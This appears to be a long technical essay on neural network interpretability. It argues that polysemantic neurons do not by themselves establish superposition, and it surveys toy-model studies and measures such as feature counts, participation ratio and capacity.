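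Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and trained with the fourth power of the error instead of its square. This penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones. For example, errors of 1 and 0 on two features have the same sum of squares as errors of about 0.71 on both, but their sum of fourth powers is twice as large. Each input was nonzero 2% of the time, so two were active on average.

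The new network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Its loss was about 28 times lower than the loss of the solution that ignores half of them. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by the mean error, was at most 0.046 for every tested exponent above 2, compared with 0.999 for squared error.

Each feature had large positive weights, averaging 0.34, on five to seven neurons and slightly negative weights on the rest. Each neuron served 10 to 12 features, so every neuron was polysemantic. The ratio n/m was 2. The set of neurons with large positive weights for a feature, called its codeword, determined which feature the network computed. When the researchers moved the activations produced by one feature onto the codeword of another, the strongest output was always the second feature. The output weights were close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights.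 A pseudoinverse is the standard best approximation to an inverse when none exists.

The drawback of sharing is that an active feature leaks into the outputs of features whose codewords overlap with its own. The network limits this leakage by shrinking all its outputs, so it consistently underestimates the true values. A simplified network used the same codewords but had only three adjustable numbers: one for the large weights, one for the small weights and one for the scale of the output. Its loss was just 1.13 times that of the trained network. A hand-designed code in which every feature used five neurons had a similar loss, 1.12 times that of the trained network, so the exact choice of codewords seems to matter little.

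In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found a similarly sharp effect of the loss in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. They compared the interference that remains under the best linear readout with the theoretical minimum for the same number of features and dimensions. Networks trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, while those trained with the fourth power of the error were within 0.02% of the minimum. But random codes of various shapes also came within 0.05% of it, so low interference is poor evidence that training produced a special arrangement.

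The fourth-power result is good evidence that a trained network can use shared neurons to compute more functions than it has neurons. But the task is unusually simple, since every function is a ReLU of a single input, and the sharing appeared only after the researchers changed the loss.

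## Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer with more features than dimensions always has polysemantic neurons, but a layer with fewer features than dimensions can have them too. In *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Chan groups the possible reasons into three kinds: orthogonal features that are not aligned with the neuron axes, features that are not linear, and representations with no meaningful features at all. Other researchers have added chance effects of initialization, protection against noise, and the choice of training loss. A change of axes can give every feature its own neuron only if the feature directions are linearly independent, and in some of these cases they are not.

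### A weak pull toward the neuron axes

Orthogonal features that share a ReLU can still interact, so a nonlinearity favors giving each feature its own neuron. Chan argues that this effect is weak when features are sparse, because many of the errors caused by sharing a neuron occur only when two features are present together.

Suppose neuron 1 computes ReLU(French + dog) and neuron 2 computes ReLU(French − dog), where each feature is 0 or 1. Before the ReLU, the French direction is (1, 1) and the dog direction is (1, −1), which are orthogonal. The next layer can read French from neuron 2, and dogs from neuron 1 minus neuron 2:

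| French, dog | neurons | readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

The readout fails only when both features are present, in which case the total squared error is 2. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, the average error is 0.0002, compared with 0.02 for a network that always outputs zero. The mixed neurons remove 99% of the error, and moving each feature to its own neuron would remove only the last 1%. Regularization or random variation in the gradients can easily outweigh such a small gain.

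Chan tried this informally with small networks that computed the absolute values of sparse inputs, or the logical AND of pairs of inputs. The networks had enough neurons for an exact solution with aligned features, but with many training settings they got stuck at a low, nonzero loss. Wider networks reached zero loss and still didn't learn monosemantic neurons. An aligned solution would also have had zero loss, so the loss can't explain why they didn't learn one. Chan suspects that initialization and training dynamics play a part.

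In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to reconstruct 512 sparse features that had been compressed into 64 dimensions. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response, measured with one feature active at a time. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. Starting the biases near −1 produced highly monosemantic networks at all the learning rates.

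A shortage of neurons therefore didn't cause the polysemanticity in the other networks. But the 512 features reached the neurons through only 64 dimensions, so these layers are not a clear example of polysemanticity without superposition.

In the French and dog example, a rotation before the ReLU would give each feature its own axis. A researcher can apply that rotation to recorded activations, but can't build it into the weights without changing what the network computes, because a ReLU layer allows only reordering and positive rescaling of its neurons.

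### Collisions at initialization

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "incidental polysemanticity" for polysemanticity that arises when features end up on the same neuron by chance, even though there are enough neurons for all of them. A preliminary report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the process in a toy network with no biases and at least as many neurons as features. The network maps an input f to a linear hidden layer, h = Wf, and then to the output ReLU(Wᵀh). Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. Training minimizes the squared error plus an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

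Apart from the penalty, a solution is perfect if every column of W has length 1 and no two columns have a positive inner product. Giving each feature its own neuron and storing two features on one neuron as an antipodal pair, with weights 1 and −1, both meet these conditions.

The L1 penalty makes the neuron axes special here. A column of length 1 adds λ to the loss if it lies along one neuron axis, but 1.41λ if it lies halfway between two. Without the penalty, rotating the hidden layer would not change the loss.

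During training, each column gradually loses all but one of its weights. The squared error pushes a weight w away from zero at a rate proportional to (1 − ‖w_i‖²)w, where ‖w_i‖ is the length of the column, while the penalty pulls it toward zero at a constant rate. Ignoring constant factors, weights larger than λ/(1 − ‖w_i‖²) grow and smaller ones shrink. If λ is 0.001 and the squared length is 0.99, this threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.15 grows. As the small weights vanish, the squared length approaches 1. When it reaches 0.995, the threshold is 0.2 and the same weight starts to shrink. The last weight left is usually the one that was largest at the start.

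Any two features have their largest initial weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron soon stops representing one or both. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the output ReLU removes the interference and the neuron continues to represent both features. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/4m.

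The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and found the formula fairly accurate. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest network and four in the widest. A network with 256 features would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

No change of axes can separate two features that share a neuron in this way, because their directions lie on one line. If 64 of 256 neurons each represent two features and 128 represent one, the remaining 64 neurons are idle, and the 256 feature directions span only 192 dimensions. The layer has no more features than neurons, but the feature directions are linearly dependent, so the layer fails Elhage and colleagues' invertibility test. Incidental polysemanticity occurs "without superposition" only if we compare the number of features with the total number of neurons, including the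 idle ones.

To separate the two features, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights of each copy, and training for a few more steps. Each copy might then come to represent one feature.

The toy network relies heavily on the assumption that features never occur together, because the two features of an antipodal pair cancel when both are present. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that the assumption mattered, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely do. They also acknowledged that an L1 penalty on activations is uncommon in practice. Lecomte and colleagues report in their later paper that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental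 polysemanticity.

Chance seems unlikely to be the main cause in large language models. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that polysemantic structure transfers across architectures and training regimes. Random collisions would rarely repeat. In a toy layer with 4,096 neurons, a given pair of features would share a neuron in about one training run in 8,000.

### A spare neuron for a noisy layer

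Dropout is a training technique that sets a random fraction of a layer's neurons to zero. If each feature has a single neuron, dropping that neuron removes the feature. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) argues that networks can reduce this risk by spreading information redundantly over shared neurons, much as error-correcting codes protect messages.

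For example, a layer could store French on neuron 1, dogs on neuron 2 and the sum of the two on neuron 3. If one neuron is known to have failed, a decoder can recover both features from the other two. Monosemantic neurons would have to store each feature twice to give the same protection, which takes four neurons instead of three.

The benefit grows with depth. According to Marshall and Kirchner, a code without redundancy loses a further fraction D of its information at every dropout layer, so its capacity falls from C to C(1 − D)^N after N layers. An error-correcting code can carry C(1 − D) through all N layers, because each layer can correct errors before passing the signal on. With 20% dropout and ten layers, the error-correcting code keeps 80% of the original capacity, compared with 11% without redundancy. A layer in superposition does badly under repeated dropout because it has used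 its spare capacity to store more features.

Marshall and Kirchner trained a deep autoencoder with dropout and estimated how much information about the input reached each layer. After training, the information no longer decayed exponentially with depth. In an image network, they measured the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which show how the variance is spread across directions. More dropout generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. But rotating a layer's activations leaves these eigenvalues unchanged, so they cannot show whether its neurons are polysemantic. The experiments are good evidence that dropout encourages redundancy, but much weaker evidence that redundancy explains the polysemantic neurons researchers have found.

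A change of axes can remove the polysemanticity in the three-neuron example because the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are linearly independent. The change has to skew the space, since the directions are 60 degrees apart and a rotation preserves angles. French and dogs can then each have their own neuron, which leaves the third neuron empty. But the layer would lose its protection against dropout, because dropping French's or dogs' neuron would destroy that feature.

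### One neuron for two predictions

The training loss can also favor polysemantic neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried to prevent superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. They found that neurons could still be polysemantic.

Their explanation uses a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present on each input, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three. Its average cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss falls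 to ln 2, or about 0.69. With squared error, the loss would be 0.5 in both cases.

Neither a change of axes nor a decoder can separate A from B here, because the neuron is in the same state for both. The model has stored only "A or B", rather than two features in one dimension.

### Multiplying x by y

Some neurons look polysemantic because they compute an intermediate quantity that the network needs. Chan gives the example of a network with one layer of ReLU neurons that has to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural method is to use the identity

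xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For 3 and 5, this gives 64/4 − 4/4 = 15.

ReLU neurons can approximate each square with straight segments. If s = x + y and s is not negative, then s + 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ... equals s² at every whole number and stays within 0.25 of it in between. The neuron that computes ReLU(s − 1) fires when either x or y is large, so a researcher who varied one input at a time would conclude that it responds to two features. Superposition is not the cause, because the problem has only two dimensions.

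Before the ReLU, a change of axes could separate x from y. Neurons for x + y weight the two inputs equally and neurons for x − y give them opposite signs, so the directions for x and y are linearly independent. But the sums and differences that the network uses would then no longer lie along single axes.

Changing the list of features makes more sense. If x + y and x − y are the features, each neuron responds to only one of them. The computation is a reason to accept the sum as a feature here, even though sparsity was a reason to reject "French plus dog". Chan agrees that the example is arguably a matter of perspective. But it isn't purely hypothetical, since small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) represent numbers by sines and cosines and seem to multiply them partly in this way.

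### Regions and bits

The multiplication example still has features with fixed directions before the ReLU. Black and colleagues argue that a direction alone may not determine how the rest of a network processes an activation. A flat boundary divides a ReLU neuron's input space into a side where the neuron is on and a side where it is off. Together, a network's neurons divide the space into regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the network applies one linear map and adds a constant. Crossing a boundary switches a neuron on or off and changes the map.

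Increasing an activation without changing its direction can therefore change the result. Suppose later neurons score "cougar" as h and "cheetah" as 2 ReLU(h − 1). At h = 1 cougar wins by 1 to 0, but at h = 3 cheetah wins by 4 to 3. Black and colleagues saw this in InceptionV1, which classified a picture of a cougar as a cheetah when they scaled up a hidden layer's activations.

They propose regions of neighboring polytopes as the basic units of meaning, and report that such regions can be monosemantic where directions are not. However, the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Chan also cautions that the scaling result may not apply to modern transformers, where RMSNorm cancels a uniform scaling of the residual stream.

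A linear change of axes moves the polytopes along with the activations, so it can't in general give each region its own neuron. The equation h = Wf also no longer describes the representation, so there are no columns of W to count or compare.

Chan's most extreme example has no meaningful features. It comes from networks that theorists designed to memorize data by extracting the binary digits of a number. For a whole number x from 0 to 15, ReLU(x − 7) − ReLU(x − 8) gives the first of four binary digits. Subtracting 8 times that digit from x and applying the same formula with 3 and 4 in place of 7 and 8 gives the second digit. For 13, the full procedure gives 1101.

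If a network numbered 16 unrelated facts in binary, from 0 to 15, four neurons could store the digits, and each would be active for eight facts. These neurons would look polysemantic, and no change of axes could give each fact its own neuron. But each neuron is monosemantic if we count the digits as features. If we count the facts instead, fact 0 has a zero column, and the other 15 share four dimensions, as in Thorpe's code for colored shapes.

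Chan doubts that training would find the published constructions, which often need weights too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. A network that memorizes a lot of uniformly distributed data might still learn some dense binary code. Jake Mendel, who commented on a draft of Chan's post, pointed out that current techniques could not cleanly distinguish such a code from other causes of polysemanticity.

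### Citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean

Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is hard to think of a useful intermediate quantity that would combine these four. Chan accepts that neither off-axis features nor the multiplication example explains such clear cases, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial share of observed polysemanticity.

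Incidental polysemanticity also fits this neuron poorly, although it can combine any two features, even unrelated ones. In the toy network, a neuron holds at most two features and has a positive activation for only one of them. The language model applies a ReLU to its neurons, which would erase the negative activation. The cross-entropy argument allows a neuron to fire for several unrelated things, but it has been worked out only for layers where one neuron is active at a time, which is not true of ordinary MLP layers.

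In 2024, Chan had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, or even a clear idea of what one would involve. The models that Bricken and colleagues trained with one active neuron come close, but their design ruled out superposition, so they don't show that neurons in an ordinary language model can be polysemantic without it.

More recently, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, activations were more similar when the two sentences used the same word in different senses than when they used different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words. The researchers conclude that neurons which respond to a word regardless of its sense should not count as evidence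 of superposition.

Their correction for this effect reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound, but it leaves about 90% of the flagged neurons unexplained. The reclassified neurons are word detectors, which are monosemantic, so they don't provide the example that Chan lacked. A full demonstration would have to show that a neuron in an ordinary model responds to unrelated features, and that the directions of all the layer's features are linearly independent. That requires a complete list of the layer's features, which researchers don't have for any large language model.

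## From polysemantic neurons to claims about superposition

Without a complete list of features to count, arguments that large language models use superposition often start from their neurons. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Many neurons respond to unrelated things.
2. Training had a reason to give each feature its own neuron.
3. The features failed to line up with the neurons because there were too many of them.
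4. The layer therefore represents more features than it has dimensions, and the more polysemantic its neurons are, the more superposition it has.

Inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons reverses the theorem that a layer in superposition always has a polysemantic neuron. Finding such a neuron can still be good evidence of superposition, but the strength of that evidence depends on q, the probability that one would appear without superposition. Because superposition guarantees a polysemantic neuron, finding one multiplies the odds of superposition by 1/q. If the probability of superposition was 50% beforehand, it rises to 91% when q is 10% and to 67% when q is 50%, but stays at 50% when q is 100%.

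### How many neurons are polysemantic?

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, then predict each neuron's activations from its explanation alone. They scored each explanation by what is essentially the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7. An explanation scoring 0.7 captures about half the variance in the neuron's activations (0.7² = 0.49).

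The score measures whether a neuron has a good short description, not how many features it responds to, so it doesn't show that the other 98% are polysemantic. Suppose a row of W has one entry of 0.5 and a hundred entries of 0.06, and the features are independent with equal variance. The neuron is monosemantic under a cutoff of 20%, yet a perfect explanation of its main feature reaches a correlation of only 0.64. Conversely, the explanation "cats or cars" could score very well on a polysemantic neuron.

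In 2020, Mor Geva and colleagues had people read the texts that most strongly activated neurons in a small language model and note recurring patterns. The readers found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. But a pattern could be anything from a repeated word to a general topic, and a neuron's patterns could be related.

Any such test also needs a comparison with random directions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns among the strongest examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons. A random direction usually mixes many features, so one clear theme in a neuron's strongest examples is weak evidence that the neuron is monosemantic. Judging neurons by their strongest examples may therefore undercount polysemantic ones, while judging them by low explanation scores may overcount them. Neurons can still differ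 from random directions. When Bau and colleagues scored AlexNet's neurons against labeled concepts, 80% fewer concepts had a detector after a random rotation of the axes.

Polysemantic neurons certainly exist. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is hard to explain away, and every serious study of realistic image or text models that Chan knew of had found others. But researchers lack a trustworthy count of them.

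### Did training favor aligned features?

In the residual stream, nothing in the architecture pushes features to line up with coordinates. Ten features in random directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream would make nearly every coordinate polysemantic, and so would ten million. Here q is close to 100%, so polysemantic coordinates are almost no evidence of superposition. The same is true of the values in an attention head and of word embeddings. Elhage and colleagues note that word embeddings can still be in superposition, so the failure of this step undermines the argument for superposition without showing that superposition is absent.

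MLP layers are more promising because their nonlinear functions act on each neuron separately. According to Elhage and colleagues, this encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

The incentive to give each feature its own neuron can be small. In the earlier example, two ReLU neurons compute French plus dog and French minus dog. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, giving each its own neuron would remove only the last 1% of the error. This gain shrinks as the features become rarer.

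Sparsity also makes superposition worthwhile, as the antipodal pair showed, so the features that favor superposition are the ones under the least pressure to align with the neurons. In these toy cases, q is highest under the conditions that make superposition most likely.

### Were there too many features?

Elhage and colleagues illustrate polysemanticity with two diagrams. In one, there are no more features than neurons, but the features have not aligned with the neurons despite an incentive to do so. In the other, the features cannot align because there are more of them than neurons. Both situations produce polysemantic neurons, so we cannot tell from observing them which situation holds.

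Chance collisions at initialization, protection against noise and useful intermediate quantities are other possible explanations for polysemantic neurons, and each raises q. Shi and colleagues conclude that polysemantic responses alone are not enough to identify the source of the mixing. In their view, a collection of neuron labels is also not enough to determine the number of features or the geometry of their directions.

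A separate argument for superposition doesn't depend on examining neurons. Language involves an enormous number of properties, most of them rare, and a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly orthogonal directions. A network that could use these directions with little downside would probably benefit from doing so. This makes superposition plausible, but it doesn't show how many properties a particular layer represents. As Chan points out, the world might contain ten million features while a model with 10,000 dimensions represents only ten of them.

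### Why the argument cannot give an amount

Even if every earlier step holds, the argument shows only that the layer has more features than neurons, possibly by just one. For example, 1,001 feature directions can spread out evenly in 1,000 dimensions, with an inner product of −0.001 between every pair. Any 1,000 of these directions are linearly independent, so every neuron responds to at least two features, whichever axes we choose. All 1,000 neurons are therefore polysemantic, even though the ratio of features to neurons, n/m, is only 1.001. They would also all be polysemantic with a million features in random directions, where n/m is 1,000.

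The number of features per neuron is more informative than the share of polysemantic neurons, but it is not enough to show superposition either. Suppose each neuron responds to r features on average, and each feature uses k neurons on average. Counting the sizeable entries of W by rows gives m × r, and counting them by columns gives the same total as n × k, so n/m = r/k.

| Code | Features per neuron (r) | Neurons per feature (k) | n/m |
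|---|---|---|---|
| code A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| code B | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| ten features, each on its own pair of five neurons | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| compressed computation: 100 functions on 50 neurons | 10–12 | 5–7 | 2 |

Neurons in code A and in the five-neuron code respond to equally many features, but the second code has twice as many features per dimension. If we treat the 3.6 patterns in Geva and colleagues' study as features, n/m would be 3.6 if each feature used one neuron, 1 if each used 3.6 neurons, and 0.36 if each used ten. Researchers who study neurons one at a time can estimate r, but they learn nothing about k.

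### How the two ideas merged

*Toy Models of Superposition* may have encouraged people to equate polysemanticity with superposition. Elhage and colleagues begin the abstract with the puzzle of polysemantic neurons, then offer a toy model in which polysemanticity "can be fully understood" as a result of superposition. This claim is about the toy model, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily take it as a general explanation.

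"Toy Models of Superposition" defines polysemanticity and superposition separately, and treats alignment with the neurons as a separate property. But it later treats agreement with the polysemantic neurons seen in real networks as the best available check on its toy models. The check is sensible because it rules out theories that predict only monosemantic neurons, but it can't distinguish superposition from features that lie at an angle to the neuron axes without being in superposition.

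*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, another early paper on the subject, by Adam Scherlis and colleagues (2022), focuses on a quantity called capacity. Shi and colleagues explain that capacity depends only on the feature directions and the inner products between them. Rotating a layer can therefore make all its neurons polysemantic without changing any feature's capacity.

The word "superposition" adds to the confusion because it has a different meaning in quantum physics. An electron whose spin points sideways is in an equal superposition of "up" and "down" when described along the vertical axis, but in a single basis state when described along the horizontal axis. Whether a quantum state counts as a superposition therefore depends on the basis, much as polysemanticity depends on the neuron axes. Someone who applies the physics meaning to interpretability would expect a suitable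 rotation to remove superposition.

By 2024, Chan had noticed that many researchers and grant-makers treated polysemanticity and superposition as the same concept, even though most written references distinguished them. Chan, who had worked as a grant-maker, blamed the confusion for muddled research proposals and many wasted hours, though this account reflects only one person's experience.

### Overstating superposition

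People who equate polysemanticity with superposition can overestimate how much superposition a model has, because they treat every polysemantic neuron as evidence of it. Recent surveys and textbooks contain traces of this error, often next to a correct definition.

Barez and colleagues, for example, list widespread polysemanticity first among the empirical evidence for superposition, and elsewhere give superposition as a reason that neurons respond to several concepts. They then warn that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves imply superposition, citing Lecomte and colleagues' work on networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The full passage gives the right idea, but someone who reads only the list of evidence may conclude that polysemanticity is enough to show superposition.

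A chapter of the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* includes in the superposition view the claim that neurons are polysemantic because their axes need not match the feature directions. This mismatch does not require more features than neurons. The same chapter describes nearly orthogonal directions as the easiest solution when the features fit in the layer. Code A has exactly orthogonal directions, yet all four of its neurons are polysemantic. Elsewhere, the chapter distinguishes neurons, which are coordinates set by the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

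Sparse autoencoder results can lead to a similar overstatement. Barez and colleagues cite the millions of features recovered with these methods as further evidence for superposition, but researchers choose the dictionary's size. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, used a dictionary with 32 times as many directions as the layer had dimensions. That ratio does not show how many features the layer has, and they do not present it as if it did. Dictionary methods can also recover interpretable features from layers without superposition, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge.

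Some experiments change polysemanticity and the number of dimensions together, which makes their results hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into sub-neurons with fewer connections each, while keeping the total number of nonzero parameters fixed. On logic tasks, this lowered measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where many features had shared each neuron. The gain in accuracy could come from having fewer features on each neuron. But splitting also adds neurons, so the gain could instead come from having fewer features per dimension.

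### Understating superposition

The opposite error is to infer from clean neurons that a layer has little or no superposition. Code B is a counterexample because three of its four neurons respond to a single feature. The earlier layer with 800 features on 400 neurons is another, since every neuron in it counts as monosemantic under a cutoff.

In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret by replacing the usual activation function with one that lets strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. More neurons then seemed to have a clear meaning. But the researchers also found evidence that the change had hidden other features and made them harder to interpret, which a count of neurons with clear meanings would not show.

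InceptionV1's curve detectors are among the best-known examples of clean neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors for orientations that the known neurons did not cover. This shows that researchers can miss features even in layers whose neurons they have studied closely. It doesn't prove superposition, because the extra directions might fit into dimensions that other features leave free.

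### Rotations that solve a different problem

A method that finds better axes can remove polysemanticity without reducing superposition. Chan had sometimes heard researchers, some of them very senior, suggest that an existing idea from neuroscience or machine learning would solve superposition. Almost all of these ideas addressed polysemanticity that had causes other than superposition.

Chan's main example is disentangled representation learning, which tries to make separate coordinates of a representation track separate factors, such as an object's position, size and color. Work in this field almost always assumes far fewer factors than dimensions. A method that separates six factors in ten dimensions may make every neuron monosemantic, but that result is not evidence that it could handle 20 features in ten dimensions.

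The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition correctly, but then describes the result as a "basis mismatch" and concludes from the success of sparse autoencoders that researchers had been using "the wrong coordinate system". This is a good description of code A, where a rotation gives every feature its own neuron. It is incomplete for a layer in superposition, which represents more than m features in an m-dimensional space, because every coordinate system for that space has exactly m axes.

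A sparse autoencoder does more than change the coordinates. Van Duijn and colleagues describe its aim as learning a linear map into a higher-dimensional space, although the encoder they define later includes a ReLU. The ReLU is essential. For the antipodal pair h = French − dog, every output of a linear map is a multiple of h, so any output that rises with one feature must fall with the other. Separating them takes a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU decoder described earlier.

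In an appendix, Mamalakis and colleagues confuse the two properties when they define a representation as monosemantic if W aligns with the identity matrix "(or a rotation of it)". A few lines later, they call a neuron polysemantic if its row has two or more nonzero entries. By these definitions, the earlier layer rotated by 45 degrees is monosemantic even though both its neurons are polysemantic.

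The phrase would be correct for layers without superposition, because a rotation keeps the columns of W at right angles. The appendix correctly states that superposition necessarily leads to polysemantic neurons. The slip doesn't affect the paper's experiments, which compare how stable explanations of the model's predictions are with and without a sparse autoencoder.

### The unmeasured shares

It is unclear how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition. Shi and colleagues consider three explanations: features at an angle to the neuron axes, redundancy that protects against noise in training, and a shortage of dimensions. They report that nobody has measured how much each contributes. Toy models show that a shortage of dimensions can produce polysemantic neurons, but not how often it does so in practice. Without such measurements, nobody can put a reliable value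 on q.

The closest available figure is that roughly 10% of the GPT-2 neurons flagged as polysemantic turned out to be word detectors. This estimates the share of neurons that were wrongly flagged, but it doesn't explain why the others are polysemantic.

Dividing polysemanticity among its causes also requires a rule, since several causes can affect the same neuron. One option is to find the axes with the fewest polysemantic neurons and attribute only those neurons' polysemanticity to superposition. In the rotated version of code B, all four neurons are polysemantic, but only one is in the best axes, so the rule attributes a quarter of the polysemanticity to superposition and the rest to the choice of axes. For red, green and blue in two dimensions, both neurons are polysemantic in any axes, so superposition accounts for all of their polysemanticity. Applying the rule requires the feature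 directions, which researchers can only estimate in a trained language model.

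## Measures of superposition and what each depends on

Counting polysemantic neurons cannot show how much superposition a layer has, so researchers have proposed other measures. The simplest is n/m, which is 1 for code A (four features on four polysemantic neurons) and 1.25 for code B (five features on four neurons, two of them an antipodal pair). But using n/m requires a list of features and a decision about which of them the layer represents. Other measures are designed to settle that decision or avoid it, and each therefore depends on something extra.

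### Adding up column lengths

In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, each column of W has a length of about 1 or 0, so they estimate the number of represented features by summing the columns' squared lengths. Dividing this sum by m gives 4/4 = 1 for code A and 5/4 = 1.25 for code B. They call the sum "basis-independent", which holds for rotations but not for maps that stretch or skew the space.

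"Toy Models of Superposition" measured the number of dimensions per feature in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. As the features became sparser, this number fell unevenly, tending to stick at 1 and at 1/2. At 1/2, the networks had arranged their features in antipodal pairs.

The sum depends on the scale of W. If we double every entry of W and halve the weights that read from the layer, the network computes the same outputs, but the sum quadruples and code A appears to have four features per dimension. A smaller error of the same kind occurs in trained toy networks. If the output bias is −0.1, a column needs a squared length of 1.1 to reproduce a feature value of 1, so the sum counts five such features as 5.5.

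Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, avoid the problem by using a participation ratio. They square the sum of the squared column lengths and divide by the sum of the fourth powers of the column lengths. If k columns have the same nonzero length and the rest are zero, the ratio is k, whatever that length is. Divided by the number of dimensions, the ratio is again 1 for code A and 1.25 for code B, and doubling W does not change either value.

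They trained toy networks on 10,000 equally important and equally common features, about 50 of which were active at a time. In narrow networks, some features still had columns of substantial length while others had columns of almost zero length. Above a critical width, the networks represented every feature. The participation ratio exceeded the number of dimensions at all the widths they show, so even networks that dropped many features were in superposition.

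However, neither measure accounts for the angles between features. Suppose a layer has one neuron and stores five independent features with W = [1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Both measures give five features per dimension, although the neuron contains only their sum and no decoder can reliably separate them.

### Fractions of a dimension

Capacity takes overlap into account. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

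C_i = (w_i·w_i)² / Σ_j (w_i·w_j)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature has capacity 1 if its direction is orthogonal to all the others, and less if it overlaps any of them. All four features in code A have capacity 1. In code B, French, dogs and recipes have capacity 1, while "rhymes" and "cites a statute" have 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each.

Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality. In their trained networks, its values clustered at fractions that matched geometric arrangements: 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. The pentagon's value is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5 because the squares of each direction's inner products with the other four add up to 1.5.

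The capacities of all the features add up to at most m. Codes A and B both reach the maximum of 4, but the average capacity is 1 for code A and 0.8 for code B. When the total reaches m, the average is m/n, the inverse of the number of features per dimension.

Rotating the layer or rescaling all of W leaves every capacity unchanged, but skewing the space can change them. The two directions from earlier, 60 degrees apart, each have capacity 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, which rises to 1 when an invertible map makes them orthogonal. A capacity below 1 therefore shows that a feature overlaps another, but it doesn't show that the layer has more features than dimensions.

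Capacity also depends on the units of individual features. Doubling the column for "rhymes" in code B raises that feature's capacity to 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 and lowers the capacity of "cites a statute" to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

If the features are independent and have equal variance, C_i is the squared correlation between a feature and a readout along its own direction. Capacity therefore does not measure what a ReLU decoder can recover, and each feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity of 1/2 no matter how rarely it is active.

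Scherlis and colleagues used capacity to work out which features should share dimensions. They analyzed a small network that has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its input features. In the best solution, the most important features each get a full dimension and the least important get none. Features in between get a fraction of one, but only if their kurtosis is above 3.

Suppose a feature is 0 on most inputs and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. If it is nonzero with probability p, its kurtosis is 1/p. Sharing a dimension helps only when kurtosis exceeds 3, so p must be below one third. When p is 1/11, a feature gets a full dimension if its importance exceeds some threshold, half a dimension at 60% of that threshold, and none below 20%.

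Scherlis and colleagues call features with fractional capacity "polysemantic". They note that rotated features can also make neurons polysemantic, but they don't study this cause. Under their definition, code A has no polysemantic features, even though all its neurons are polysemantic.

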